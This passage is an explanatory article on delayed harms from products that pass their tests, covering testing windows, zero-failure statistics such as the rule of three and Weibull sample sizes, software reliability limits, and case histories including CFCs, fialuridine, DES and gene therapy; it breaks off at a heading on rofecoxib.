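# Delayed harms: when a design passes its tests and does damage years later

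## Delayed harm and the testing window

A delayed harm is damage that appears, or that people recognise, only after a design has passed its tests and gone on sale. Two of the best-known examples come from products that Thomas Midgley Jr., an engineer working for General Motors, helped invent. In 1921 he and his team found that a lead compound stopped petrol engines from knocking, and by about 1930 his team had made the first commercial chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) refrigerant, sold as Freon. Companies sold both products for decades before governments took them off the general market.

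People observe almost every design for some time before releasing it. Doctors follow patients in a trial, engineers run a part under load, and toxicologists expose animals to a chemical. The testing window is the length of this observation, which is separate from the size of the test. A trial that follows ten thousand people for one year and a trial that follows one thousand people for ten years both provide ten thousand person-years of data, but only the ten-year trial can show a harm that begins in the fifth year of use.

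A test can miss a harm because it measures the wrong thing, as well as because it ends too soon. Midgley tested refrigerants for flammability and toxicity at ground level, but CFCs do their damage in the ozone layer, 15 to 30 kilometres up. A much longer test of the same kind would have given the same good result.

Observation can continue once a product is in ordinary use, and drug regulators call this collection of safety evidence postmarketing surveillance. But during each further year of observation, everyone who uses the product is exposed to any harm it may cause.

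### Five intervals between release and repair

The delay in a delayed harm has at least five parts, and different measures shorten each of them.

- Latency is the time from first exposure to damage in one person, or from first use to failure in one item. A worker who inhales asbestos dust as a young man may develop mesothelioma, a cancer, decades later.
- Build-up is the accumulation of a substance, or of wear, until it crosses a harmful level. As the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) describes, some stable chemicals collect in body fat, and predators such as seals and polar bears concentrate them further.
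- Detection lag is the time from the first damage to the point where somebody notices it and traces it to its cause. Scientists first described the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, as Deutschlandfunk's *Ozonloch über der Antarktis so klein wie selten* (2026) recalls, and atmospheric scientists now use 1980 as their benchmark for ozone before the hole.
- Response lag is the time from credible evidence of harm to effective action against it. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), an earlier volume of case histories, dates the first such signal on CFCs to 1974; governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts them, in 1987.
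- Recovery time is how long the harm continues after release stops. Ozone over the Antarctic should return to its 1980 level in the 2060s or 2070s.

Adding up the parts of the delay gives the wrong total. Suppose a material goes on sale in year 0 and causes a disease 30 years after exposure. Doctors need 5 years to trace the disease to the material, and governments need another 10 to ban it. The first patient falls ill in year 30 and the ban arrives in year 45, but people exposed in the last week before the ban fall ill in year 75. The 30-year latency counts twice, once before the first case and again after the ban. If use of the material doubles every five years, it grows eightfold between the first case and the ban, and most of the people who will ever get the disease are exposed after the first patient falls ill.

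In 2001, the European Environment Agency wrote of decades-long "'pipelines' of unstoppable consequences". It expected mesothelioma to kill many thousands of Europeans over the following fifty years, and a thinner ozone layer to cause thousands of extra skin cancers among people who were then children. Better policy in 2001 could end these harms sooner, but it could do little about exposures that had already happened.

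One product can do several kinds of damage, each with its own detection lag. Researchers identified asbestosis (scarring of the lungs) between 1906 and 1929, lung cancer from asbestos in 1955 and mesothelioma in 1960, according to *In conclusion*, the closing chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume. The chapter calls this pattern "harm expansion" and lists tobacco, lead, radiation and PCBs (a family of industrial chemicals) as further cases. It also reports that researchers kept finding damage from these agents at lower and lower exposures. A regulator who sets a limit after the first discovery may therefore address only a small part of the problem.

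Natural variation also slows detection. In 2025 the ozone hole was the fifth smallest since 1992. In 2026 it was the largest in a decade, according to American government data reported in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The amount of ozone-destroying chemicals overhead cannot have changed much in twelve months. The difference came from the weather, chiefly an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that encloses cold air over the pole. Those two years alone would suggest that the ozone layer was collapsing, but the 48-year record shows it healing. When a harm is just beginning, the same variation can make a real decline look like a run of bad years.

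The length of the response lag depends heavily on which event marks its end. The Montreal Protocol was signed 13 years after the 1974 warning, but the definition requires effective action, and the signing itself did not remove any ozone-depleting substances from the air. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather and climate agency, puts the peak of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere at around 2000. Measured to that peak, the lag was about 26 years, though part of it was due to persistence (the time a substance lasts before it breaks down) and the slow phase-out of old equipment.

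The European Environment Agency's 2013 conclusions give three reasons, related to the pace and scale of technology, why action takes so long once evidence of harm exists. By the time researchers confirm a harm, the product has often changed, and its makers can argue that the new version is safe. Where the initial investment was huge, as with chemical plants, owners want to recover their money before they accept serious restrictions. And when a technology spreads very widely, the people who monitor it can't keep up. All three reasons seem plausible, and the first would matter more if products changed faster. But they are generalisations from case histories, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

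The ozone recovery dates in the list above are less certain than a single year suggests. The UN-backed WMO assessment of 2022 put recovery at around 2066 for the Antarctic, 2045 for the Arctic and 2040 for the rest of the world, if current policies hold. In 2025 NASA and NOAA, the American space and atmospheric agencies, gave the late 2060s for the Antarctic. They noted that banned chemicals are still leaking slowly from old building insulation and landfills, as Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) reports. A year later the researchers' estimate was the 2070s. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) announces a full new assessment for the end of 2026, so the 2022 estimates will soon be out of date.

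Part of the trouble is a forecast that proved wrong. The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use up as raw material for other chemicals, because negotiators thought only about 0.5 per cent of the amount would escape and expected this use to decline. A study in *Nature Communications* in April 2026 found that the use had instead grown by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, with about 3.6 per cent escaping. As Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) summarises it, these leaks could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11), to about 2073. That implies recovery in about 2066 without the leaks, whereas the WMO's 2022 assessment gives 2040 for the same region. The two must be measuring recovery in different ways, so it is safer to rely on the seven-year delay than on the date. The treaty has phased out nearly 99 per cent of the substances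 it bans, but it rested on this untested assumption for decades.

### Late, rare and discounted harms

Some harms surface after release because they are rare, not because they are delayed. Suppose a drug causes a severe reaction within a week, but only in one patient in 50,000. A trial of 3,000 patients will most likely miss it, and the first reports will arrive after the drug goes on sale, so the harm will look delayed. A trial of 300,000 patients would very probably have found it in the first week.

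A larger trial does not help detect mesothelioma if it ends too early. Researchers could follow a million asbestos workers through their first year of exposure and find no cases. More funding can add the subjects needed to detect rare harms much more easily than it can add the time needed to detect late ones. Harms that are both rare and late are the hardest to detect, because a study must be large and also keep track of people for decades while they move house, change jobs and die of other causes.

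Some harms are delayed because a substance has to build up. These harms often depend on the total amount of the substance in the world, which a small test never produces, however long it runs. Observing one refrigerator for sixty years would have revealed nothing about ozone, because the harm came from millions of them. The evidence had to come from measurements of the atmosphere or from a calculation.

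Other harms were neither hidden nor rare, but those in charge set aside people's suspicions about them. Lead in petrol is the standard example. Physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and some objected publicly in the 1920s. A longer testing window helps little when there is no rule for responding to warnings and nobody with both the power and the will to act on them.

The European Environment Agency's 2001 volume makes a related distinction between uncertainty, where people know which harm to look for but not its size or likelihood, and ignorance, where they don't know that there is anything to look for. CFCs show that a product can pass from ignorance to uncertainty. For more than forty years after Midgley's team made them, hardly anyone had reason to connect a refrigerant with the ozone layer, though the agency allows that scientists may have missed some earlier clues.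 After 1974 the possibility was in print, and each further year of sales was a decision under uncertainty. It therefore makes much more sense to ask whether a harm was foreseeable at a given date than whether it was foreseeable at all.

The European Environment Agency's two volumes of case histories suggest that neglect is a much more common problem than ignorance. Most of the cases are what the agency calls false negatives, where early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. In 2001 it judged that a lack of political will mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. But the cases are a poor guide to how common neglect is, because the agency set out to study early warnings and asked its authors to find them, so it was unlikely to include a harm that came with no warning. Hindsight also makes early warnings seem more reliable than they were. The 1898 warning about asbestos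 stands out today, while readers forget any warnings from the same years about things that turned out to be harmless.

Reviewers looked at 88 cases that somebody had described as false alarms and confirmed only four, according to the European Environment Agency's 2013 chapter, which concludes that the risk of false alarms is smaller than critics sometimes claim. This is useful against people who cite all 88 as false alarms. It doesn't show how often warnings in general prove wrong, because the reviewers started from a list of disputed cases rather than from all the warnings of some period. Also, the fact that reviewers couldn't confirm a false alarm doesn't prove that the danger was real.

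### Invention speeds up and latency stays the same

In 2001 the European Environment Agency already thought that science's power to innovate was outstripping its ability to predict the consequences. Artificial intelligence could widen that gap considerably if it cuts the time needed to find a new molecule, material or device from years to weeks. Simple arithmetic shows why faster discovery matters even if no single design becomes more dangerous.

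If an industry releases 20 new designs a year and late harms take 25 years to appear, then at any moment about 500 designs are in use whose late harms nobody has had time to see. If one design in a hundred carries such a harm, five of the 500 are harmful and unrecognised. If AI raises the rate to 200 designs a year and late harms still take 25 years to appear, the number of designs too new to judge grows to 5,000, of which 50 are harmful and unrecognised.

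The calculation's assumptions may be wrong. The 200 designs might be sold to the same people who would have bought the 20, so total exposure would not change and each design would have a tenth as many users. That would limit the damage any one design could do, but with fewer victims per design, each harm would look rarer and take longer to trace. AI might also help researchers predict slow damage, so that they could identify it before the 25 years had passed. Or it might produce designs further from anything people have long experience with, in which case one in a hundred would be too low an estimate.

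Delaying every release until the slowest harms have had time to appear would also do harm. Freon replaced refrigerants that were poisonous, flammable or both, and a fifty-year wait would have kept those in people's kitchens for fifty more years. The wait wouldn't have revealed the damage to the ozone layer either, because nobody could measure that effect until the gas was released. Use provides evidence, so the difficulty is deciding how much use to allow before the evidence comes in. If AI shortens the time it takes to invent things but not the time that harms take to appear, how quickly should new inventions be released?

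## What a test of a given length can rule out

A clean test is one in which no harm appears. How quickly a design can safely go on sale depends partly on how much such a test proves. It makes large risks unlikely but never shows that the risk is zero. Simple arithmetic gives the largest risk that is still plausible.

### The rule of three

Suppose 300 patients take a new drug for a year and none develops liver failure. If the drug caused liver failure in 1 per cent of patients within a year, each patient would have a 99 per cent chance of avoiding it, and the chance that all 300 would avoid it would be 0.99^300, or 4.9 per cent. With a higher risk, that chance would be smaller. The 95 per cent upper bound on the one-year risk is therefore about 1 per cent.

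The same calculation works for any number of patients. If the risk is p and there are n patients, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. Taking natural logarithms (ln) of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. At that risk, the trial would have produced three cases on average. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, and limited it to samples of more than 30.

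The rule of three gives the trial size needed to exclude a rare harm. If none of 3,000 patients has a given reaction, the upper bound on its rate is 1 in 1,000. To rule out a reaction that affects 1 patient in 50,000, researchers would need about 150,000 patients and no cases.

But the bound covers only harms that occur within the test period. The trial of 300 patients above showed that the risk of liver failure in the first year is probably below 1 per cent. It gave no upper limit for the risk in the tenth year, and a leaflet based on the trial report can easily leave out the words "in the first year".

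The bound is also a poor estimate of the risk itself, because the rule of three gives the highest risk that fits the data reasonably well, and the true risk may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper bound out of caution may backfire in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. Suppose an old drug kills 1 patient in 200, and a new one has killed nobody in a trial of 300. A doctor who compared the old drug's rate with the new drug's upper bound of 1 in 100 would conclude that the new drug was twice as deadly.

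### More units or more time

Engineers face the same problem when they must show that a part will last. They usually choose a target life L, the reliability R they want (the share of units that still work at age L), and the confidence C they need. If every unit runs for the full target life and none fails, they need a sample of n = ln(1 − C) / ln R units, a formula given in ASTM's *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing* (2021). For 99 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence, they need 299 units, almost the same as the 300 patients above. *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing* (2023) applies the same formula to parts of artificial heart valves.

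To test a thirty-year product in less than thirty years by using more units, engineers have to assume something about the hazard rate, which is the chance of failure per unit of time among units that haven't yet failed. They often use the Weibull distribution, in which the chance that a unit survives to age t is exp(−(t/η)^b), where exp is the exponential function and η is the age by which about 63 per cent of units have failed. The shape b determines how the hazard rate changes with age. When b is 1, the rate is constant, so a working old unit is as likely to fail in the next year as a new one. When b is above 1, the rate rises because units wear out. When b is below 1, the rate falls because the weak units fail early.

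The sample size for a test of any length T follows in four steps.

1. At the target life, R = exp(−(L/η)^b), so (L/η)^b = −ln R.
2. A single unit survives the test with probability exp(−(T/η)^b). Since (T/η)^b equals (T/L)^b × (L/η)^b, this probability is R raised to the power (T/L)^b.
3. All n units survive with probability R raised to the power n × (T/L)^b.
4. Setting this probability equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives the answer:

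n = ln(1 − C) / [(T/L)^b × ln R]

The unknown η no longer appears, but the result still depends on b. The table shows how many units must be tested without a failure to demonstrate 99 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence.

| Length of test | b = 1 (constant hazard) | b = 2 | b = 3 (wear-out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2L | 150 | 75 | 38 |
| L | 299 | 299 | 299 |
| L/2 | 597 | 1,193 | 2,385 |
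| L/10 | 2,981 | 29,808 | 298,073 |

With a constant hazard rate, units and time are interchangeable, so a test one-tenth as long needs ten times as many units, but with b = 3 it needs a thousand times as many. A design that loses 1 per cent of its units by age L would then lose only 1 in 100,000 by a tenth of that age. By the rule of three, a test that short needs nearly 300,000 units, enough to expect three failures at that rate.

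Under the formula, one unit that runs for a time T also counts as much as (T/L)^b units that run for the full target life L. If b is 3, one person followed for ten years provides as much evidence as a thousand people followed for one year. Following a thousand people for ten years is therefore a hundred times as informative as following ten thousand for one year, although both total 10,000 person-years. *Building on Reliability* (Luko and Neubauer, 2021) gives a version for units that run for different lengths of time. In its example, six units run for between 250 and 750 cycles with b = 2, and the one that ran longest supplies almost a third of the evidence.

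Strict tests of this kind also reject many good designs. In an example from ASTM's guide, a part must average at least 1,000 hours before failure, and showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 hours of total running without a failure. A part that only just meets the requirement has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and a part needs a true average of about 4,330 hours to have an even chance. Allowing one failure gives good designs a better chance but requires a larger sample, 473 instead of 299 for the 99 per cent reliability in the table. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason to prefer a weaker requirement or a more convenient assumption about b.

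Some harms can't begin until a certain time has passed. If a disease never appears in the first 10 years after exposure, and researchers want to limit the risk by year 30, the ratio T/L in the formula becomes (T − 10)/(30 − 10). With b = 1, a test that ends in year 11 needs 5,962 people. If it ends in year 10, the formula divides by zero, and no number of people is enough. This is easy to overlook with the ordinary Weibull formula, which allows a tiny chance of failure at every age and so gives a finite sample size even for a test that could not detect the disease.

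### Who picks the shape

The test planner has to choose b, and a test with no failures can't check the choice, because units that never fail give almost no information about how failures spread over time. Luko and Neubauer say planners may take the value from a company's own records or from a range an industry accepts for a particular kind of failure. ASTM's guide reports values between 1.5 and 2 for the flaking of bearings, and between 4.5 and 6 for aerospace parts that fail after very many small loads. These values come from long experience with bearings and metal parts, which nobody has with a new material.

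Engineers who are unsure of b often set it to 1. The table shows that this is conservative only when the test lasts longer than the target life, although ASTM's guide calls it conservative on the grounds that a constant hazard rate requires more testing than wear-out does. *The Effect of Shape Parameters in Designing Reliability Qualification Test* (Kwon, 2011) shows that the cautious choice is the smallest plausible b if the test is longer than the target life, and the largest if it is shorter. If the test length equals the target life, b makes no difference, so Kwon suggests testing for the full target life when planners know nothing about b.

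Assuming the wrong value of b can cause a very large error. Suppose a company assumes b = 1, tests 2,981 units for a tenth of the target life and sees no failures. It claims 95 per cent confidence that 99 per cent of units will last. If b is actually 3, its confidence should be only about 3 per cent. A design that loses a tenth of its units by the target life would then pass the same test nearly three times out of four. With b = 3, the test rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only designs in which more than 63 per cent of units fail by the target life.

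Kwon's advice would protect the company, but if values of b up to 5 were plausible, a test lasting a tenth of the target life would need about 30 million units. In practice, a test that short can't support the claim.

A planner who picks b after the results are in, while the company is waiting for a certificate, can also make a design look more reliable than it is. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), which applies these tests to software that sorts cases into two groups, notes the same problem when someone chooses the software's settings after the test.

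A better approach is to let some units fail. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (2019) starts with a range of plausible values for b and runs the units until they break, so that the failure times help narrow the range. The paper on heart valves recommends reporting fractures at higher strains than the test requires, to show when and where the parts break. Extra strain or heat makes parts fail sooner, but the results apply to normal use only if the parts break in the same way.

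### A limit from critical software

Software doesn't wear out, so testers can fairly assume a constant hazard rate and run many copies for a short time instead of a few for a long time. Even so, two papers from 1993 concluded that testing could not show that the most critical software was safe enough. The best-known requirement, for civil airliners, was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion (10^9) hours. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure. An aircraft also has many critical systems, so the overall risk would be higher.

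In Bayesian statistics, an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. If the observer initially treats every failure rate as equally plausible, then after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that the program will run for a further t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, this is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For a 95 per cent chance, the prediction can cover only the next 53 hours. To have an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, the program must already have run for a billion hours without failing, which is about 114,000 years.

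An observer who already knows something about the program can claim more, but most of the extra confidence comes from the prior belief. In one example, the observer sees the program run for 1,000 hours without failing and concludes that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. For that to be reasonable, the observer must have put the chance at about 46 per cent before the test.

Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, reach a similar result by standard methods in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

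A clean run therefore supports claims only about a future period of similar length, counting the hours of all copies together. The limit is tighter for slow harms. Ten thousand copies of a program produce ten thousand hours of evidence every hour, but ten thousand refrigerators in their first year provide little evidence about their twentieth. Butler and Finelli say in a footnote that a failure rate that changed with time would require even more testing.

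Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, look back on their earlier paper and say that they never meant to set a fixed numerical limit on what testers can show, which depends on the system and on how much testing they can pay for. Cheaper computers had made it possible to simulate very long periods of use, so the main doubt was no longer about the number of hours but about the test set-up, such as whether it reliably recognises a wrong answer. They still thought that their basic message held. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter, and the protection system for a proposed British reactor had to be a hundred times as reliable as the one at the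 Sizewell B nuclear power station twenty years before.

### What similar designs add

Because a short test proves so little, much of the confidence in a new design has to come from experience with older ones. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such background knowledge is especially valuable when a trial has seen no events. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no view of it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure. Reaching 99 per cent takes 98 successes in a row.

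A product that has been on sale for five years should not count as a success, because it may still cause a harm that takes twenty-five years to appear. In a fast-moving industry, excluding such products can remove most of the list.

The new design must also be similar enough to the old ones for their record to apply, and judging similarity is harder than counting. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two programs are. The comparison is easier for physical products when each version changes little and stays in use long enough to build up a record. But even a small change can cause trouble, because strengthening one part of a structure may shift strain to a part not designed to carry it.

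Products that share an origin may share a flaw. Some engineers hoped to get round the limits on testing by having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the other versions would outvote one version's mistakes. This works very well if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Likewise, several related materials that have all done well so far may provide much less evidence than the same number of unrelated materials would.

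### People outside the sample

The rule of three applies to people like those in the trial. Suppose that 60 of the 3,000 patients in a clean trial have kidney disease. The bound for all patients is 1 in 1,000, but for those with kidney disease it is 3/60, or 5 per cent. The two figures are compatible, because if 2 per cent of patients have kidney disease and 5 per cent of them suffer the harm, and no one else does, the average risk over all patients is 1 in 1,000. Recruiting another 10,000 patients with healthy kidneys would not lower the bound for those with kidney disease. If the trial had no pregnant women, it puts no bound on the risk to them, except through what doctors already know about how drugs behave in pregnancy.

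Littlewood and Strigini say that the same software program can be much more reliable for some users than for others, and that testers could not use results from one environment to predict how it would perform in another. A test has to sample the conditions of actual use, including how long people will use the product, and a one-year trial of a new product contains nobody who has used it for twenty years.

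## Clinical trials and case reports: drugs whose harm appeared late

Regulators have agreed on how many patients should take a long-term drug before approval, and for how long. Guideline E1, from 1994, covers drugs for long-term use against diseases that don't threaten life, such as arthritis. It came from the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States set common rules. Under the guideline, published by the European Medicines Agency as *Population Exposure* (1995), a company should normally have tried the drug on about 1,500 people, including 300 to 600 who took it for six months and 100 who took it for a year.

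Applied to these groups, the rule of three gives the following limits.

| People | Time on the drug | Highest plausible risk after no cases |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 | Any length, often short | 1 in 500 |
| 300 to 600 | Six months | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 |
| 100 | One year | 3 in 100 |
| None required | More than one year | No limit |

A programme of this size should reveal any side effect that affects 1 per cent of patients within three months. It is much less likely to reveal side effects that appear later. If a drug caused liver failure in 2 per cent of patients between the seventh and twelfth months, there would still be a 13 per cent chance that no one in the one-year group would develop it. Regulators did not expect companies to measure harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

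The one-year group is small because, in the regulators' experience, most side effects begin in the first few months. The regulators admitted that their information on timing was incomplete. That experience may also be misleading, because if most trials last a few months, doctors will mostly record early side effects in them.

Regulators can ask a company for a larger or longer study if animal experiments or related drugs suggest a late harm, if the drug offers only a small benefit, or if it might add cases to an illness that is already common. But the exception for late harms helps only when somebody already suspects one.

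### Fialuridine: safe for four weeks

Fialuridine never went on sale, but its trials show that a short test can completely miss a harm that strikes most patients. The drug was an antiviral for hepatitis B that chemically imitated one of the building blocks of DNA. In the spring of 1993, doctors at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a trial that was to give it to 15 outpatients for 24 weeks. The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), written by an expert committee, reconstructs the events.

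For eight weeks the patients had only mild side effects, and the amount of virus in their blood fell steeply. From the ninth week the side effects grew worse, and doctors cut the dose for some patients and stopped it for others. Around the thirteenth week, a patient who had stopped the drug 17 days earlier went into hospital with a failing liver. The doctors ended the trial and told all the patients to stop taking the drug, but six more became severely ill over the next few weeks. Five of the seven died, and liver transplants probably saved the other two. Researchers later found that the drug gets into the DNA of mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, which may explain why the damage continued after patients stopped taking it.

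All seven were among the ten patients who had taken fialuridine for more than two months. At a risk of 70 per cent, a 13-week trial of four people would have had a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one case. The ten had taken the drug in an earlier trial, so the risk for a new patient may have been lower, but even a much lower risk would have shown up in a small group.

The earlier trials had been too short to reveal the harm. Patients had taken fialuridine, or a parent compound that the body turns into it, for at most four weeks at a time. In the largest trial of fialuridine for hepatitis B, 24 patients took it for 28 days and doctors followed them for six months. The researchers had chosen 28 days because they had little animal data on longer treatment.

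The investigators had some reason to take a warning as a sign that the treatment was working. When a hepatitis B treatment works, the immune system destroys infected liver cells and liver enzymes in the blood rise for a while, which doctors call a flare. In most other settings, the same rise is a sign of liver damage. The steep fall in the virus, a surrogate measure of the patients' health, encouraged the investigators further.

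One patient from the 28-day trial died four months after his last dose, with acid in his blood, an inflamed pancreas and a fatty liver. A gallbladder operation in between had made the cause of death harder to identify. The committee now regards him as the first certain victim of fialuridine. The investigators suspected the drug and discussed his death with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they started the longer trial. They also told the new patients about it.

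That single death, more than any statistics, led the doctors to end the 1993 trial. When a second patient fell ill in the same unusual way, they recognised the pattern and halted the trial within a day. The committee also checked whether counting deaths would have raised the alarm earlier. Only the last trial produced convincing statistical evidence that the drug was toxic, and every death in that trial came after the doctors had stopped it.

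An FDA task force argued in 1993 that researchers should assume the drug caused every illness in a trial unless they could show otherwise. The Institute of Medicine committee strongly disagreed, because many patients in these trials were already very ill and the rule would lead researchers to abandon good drugs. The committee thought nothing known beforehand should have stopped the trial. That seems fair given what the investigators knew, but it leaves open whether they needed to start treating so many patients at once.

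Ten patients began within about a month of each other, so when the first one collapsed the others had already taken a dangerous amount. If one or two had started three months earlier, the rest would have had a warning. The committee recommended that researchers consider staggering patients' start dates when they begin longer trials. It also recommended that they dose animals for at least as long as they planned to dose people, and follow patients for at least six months when a drug might alter DNA.

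### Diethylstilbestrol: cancer in the daughters

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a cheap synthetic oestrogen first made in 1938. Doctors prescribed it widely in the 1950s and 1960s to prevent miscarriages. Between five and ten million pregnant women and their unborn children received it worldwide, according to Arizona State University's *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*.

Between 1966 and 1969 Arthur Herbst, a gynaecologist at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, treated several young women for clear cell adenocarcinoma, a very rare vaginal cancer. Before 1966 the hospital had never recorded vaginal cancer in a woman under 50. "None of us had heard of it in young people," Herbst recalled in UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga*. At follow-up appointments, the patients' mothers told him they had taken DES while pregnant.

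Herbst, his colleague Howard Ulfelder and the epidemiologist David Poskanzer tested the link with a case-control study, in which researchers compare the pasts of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. For each of their eight patients, aged 15 to 22, they found four healthy women born at the same hospital within five days of her. They interviewed all the women's mothers about drugs, bleeding, earlier miscarriages, smoking, X-rays and breastfeeding.

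Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES. If one mother in ten took it in those years, the chance that at least seven of the eight would have done so by coincidence would be about 1 in 1.4 million.

The study had weaknesses. Mothers had to remember drugs they had taken about two decades earlier, and the mother of a daughter with cancer may try harder to remember. Doctors also gave DES mainly to women with bleeding or previous miscarriages, so the troubled pregnancies might have caused the cancers. Herbst and his colleagues found that bleeding and miscarriages were more common among the patients' mothers, but both were less strongly associated with the cancer than DES was, which is what we would expect if those problems mattered only because they led to a prescription.

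Further cases supported the link. Herbst (1972) gives pregnancy histories for the mothers of 66 patients. Of these mothers, 49 had taken DES or a related drug, nine had taken unidentified drugs, and eight had taken neither. The last eight cases suggest that DES does not cause every case of the disease.

Herbst's paper appeared in April 1971, and the FDA moved against the use of DES in pregnancy before the end of that year. Nearly all of the delay was due to latency, because the girls had to grow up before they fell ill.

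A trial under today's ICH rules would not have found the cancer either, because its subjects would have been the mothers and the disease struck their daughters. Even if researchers had traced the daughters, they would have found very few cases. Herbst and his colleagues looked at the records of 675 women who had received DES at another Boston hospital and found one case. At that rate, about two daughters of 1,500 treated mothers would have developed the cancer, some twenty years later and perhaps in different cities.

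### Gene therapy: the same patients, a few years later

SCID-X1 is an inherited disease that leaves boys almost without an immune system. In the first gene therapy trials for it, starting in 1999, doctors in Paris and London took blood-forming stem cells from 20 boys, used a modified mouse virus to add a working copy of the missing gene, and put the cells back. Most of the boys gained a functioning immune system, but at least five later developed leukaemia, the first five between about two and six years after treatment. Doctors could examine the cancer cells themselves for the cause.

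The virus inserts the new gene at unpredictable places in a cell's DNA. In most of the leukaemias, the new gene had landed near a gene that can drive blood cell growth, and the insertion had switched that gene on. Researchers had known this could happen but thought it very unlikely. A cell with such an insertion usually needs further mutations before it becomes cancerous, and these take years to build up, so the early results looked excellent.

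Developers moved to other kinds of virus, which they expected to be safer. One resulting treatment is elivaldogene autotemcel (eli-cel), which bluebird bio sells as Skysona. It treats cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, a genetic disease that destroys brain tissue in young boys. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2022. By then 3 of the 67 boys in its trials (4 per cent) had developed a blood cancer, and the label carried a prominent warning. By August 2025 the number had risen to 10 (15 per cent), according to BioSpace. Doctors had diagnosed the cancers between 14 months and 10 years after treatment.

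The seven new cases appeared in the same 67 boys as follow-up continued. The earlier 3 cases among 67 patients had given a 95 per cent upper bound on the risk of about 11 per cent, but only for the years observed by 2022. Many of the boys had not yet reached the age at which their cancers would appear. Some of those who are still healthy have not yet passed the ten-year mark, so the count may rise again.

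In October 2024 researchers reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on seven of the boys. They linked the cancers to insertions in cancer genes and to a build-up of other mutations, according to BioSpace's *Bluebird’s Gene Therapy Skysona Under FDA Safety Probe for Hematologic Malignancies*. This evidence does not need a control group, because the inserted viral DNA can be found in the tumour. Doctors also had an unusually complete record, since they knew the name of every patient in the trials and kept in touch with them.

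The FDA announced an investigation in November 2024. In August 2025 the FDA (2025) required a new label that limits eli-cel to boys who have no suitable matched donor for a stem cell transplant. Nine of the ten boys with cancer later had donor transplants, AABB (2025) reports, and one boy died from complications of his cancer treatment. The FDA left eli-cel on the market because the brain disease is deadly, and a 15 per cent risk of blood cancer may still be worth taking for boys with no matched donor.

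### Rare diseases and common ones

Herbst could link a drug to a cancer from eight patients because the cancer was rare, but eight cases of something as common as a heart attack would not have been enough. If a drug gives one extra person in every 1,000 a disease each year, 10,000 users will have about 10 extra cases a year.

A drug that gives a disease to one extra person in every 1,000 users each year would cause about ten extra cases a year among 10,000 users. If the disease normally strikes one person in a million each year, doctors would expect one case among these users in a century, but would see about ten in a year. If it normally strikes one person in a hundred, as heart attacks do in some older groups, they would expect 100 cases and see about 110. Chance alone moves the yearly total by about ten in either direction, so 110 would look like an ordinary year. To have an 80 per cent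 chance of detecting this increase in a one-year trial, researchers would need about 163,000 people on the drug and as many on a placebo.

Doctors are also more likely to look for the cause of a rare disease. A gynaecologist who sees a teenager with a cancer that usually occurs in old women will want to know why. When a 70-year-old has a heart attack, smoking, high blood pressure and age are all likely causes, so few doctors would suspect the patient's arthritis tablets.

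Postmarketing surveillance still depends heavily on doctors and patients reporting suspected drug reactions. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, cite an estimate that more than 90 per cent of serious reactions go unreported. They add that such reports are especially poor at revealing delayed harms or a rise in common diseases.

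### Rofecoxib: extra heart attacks

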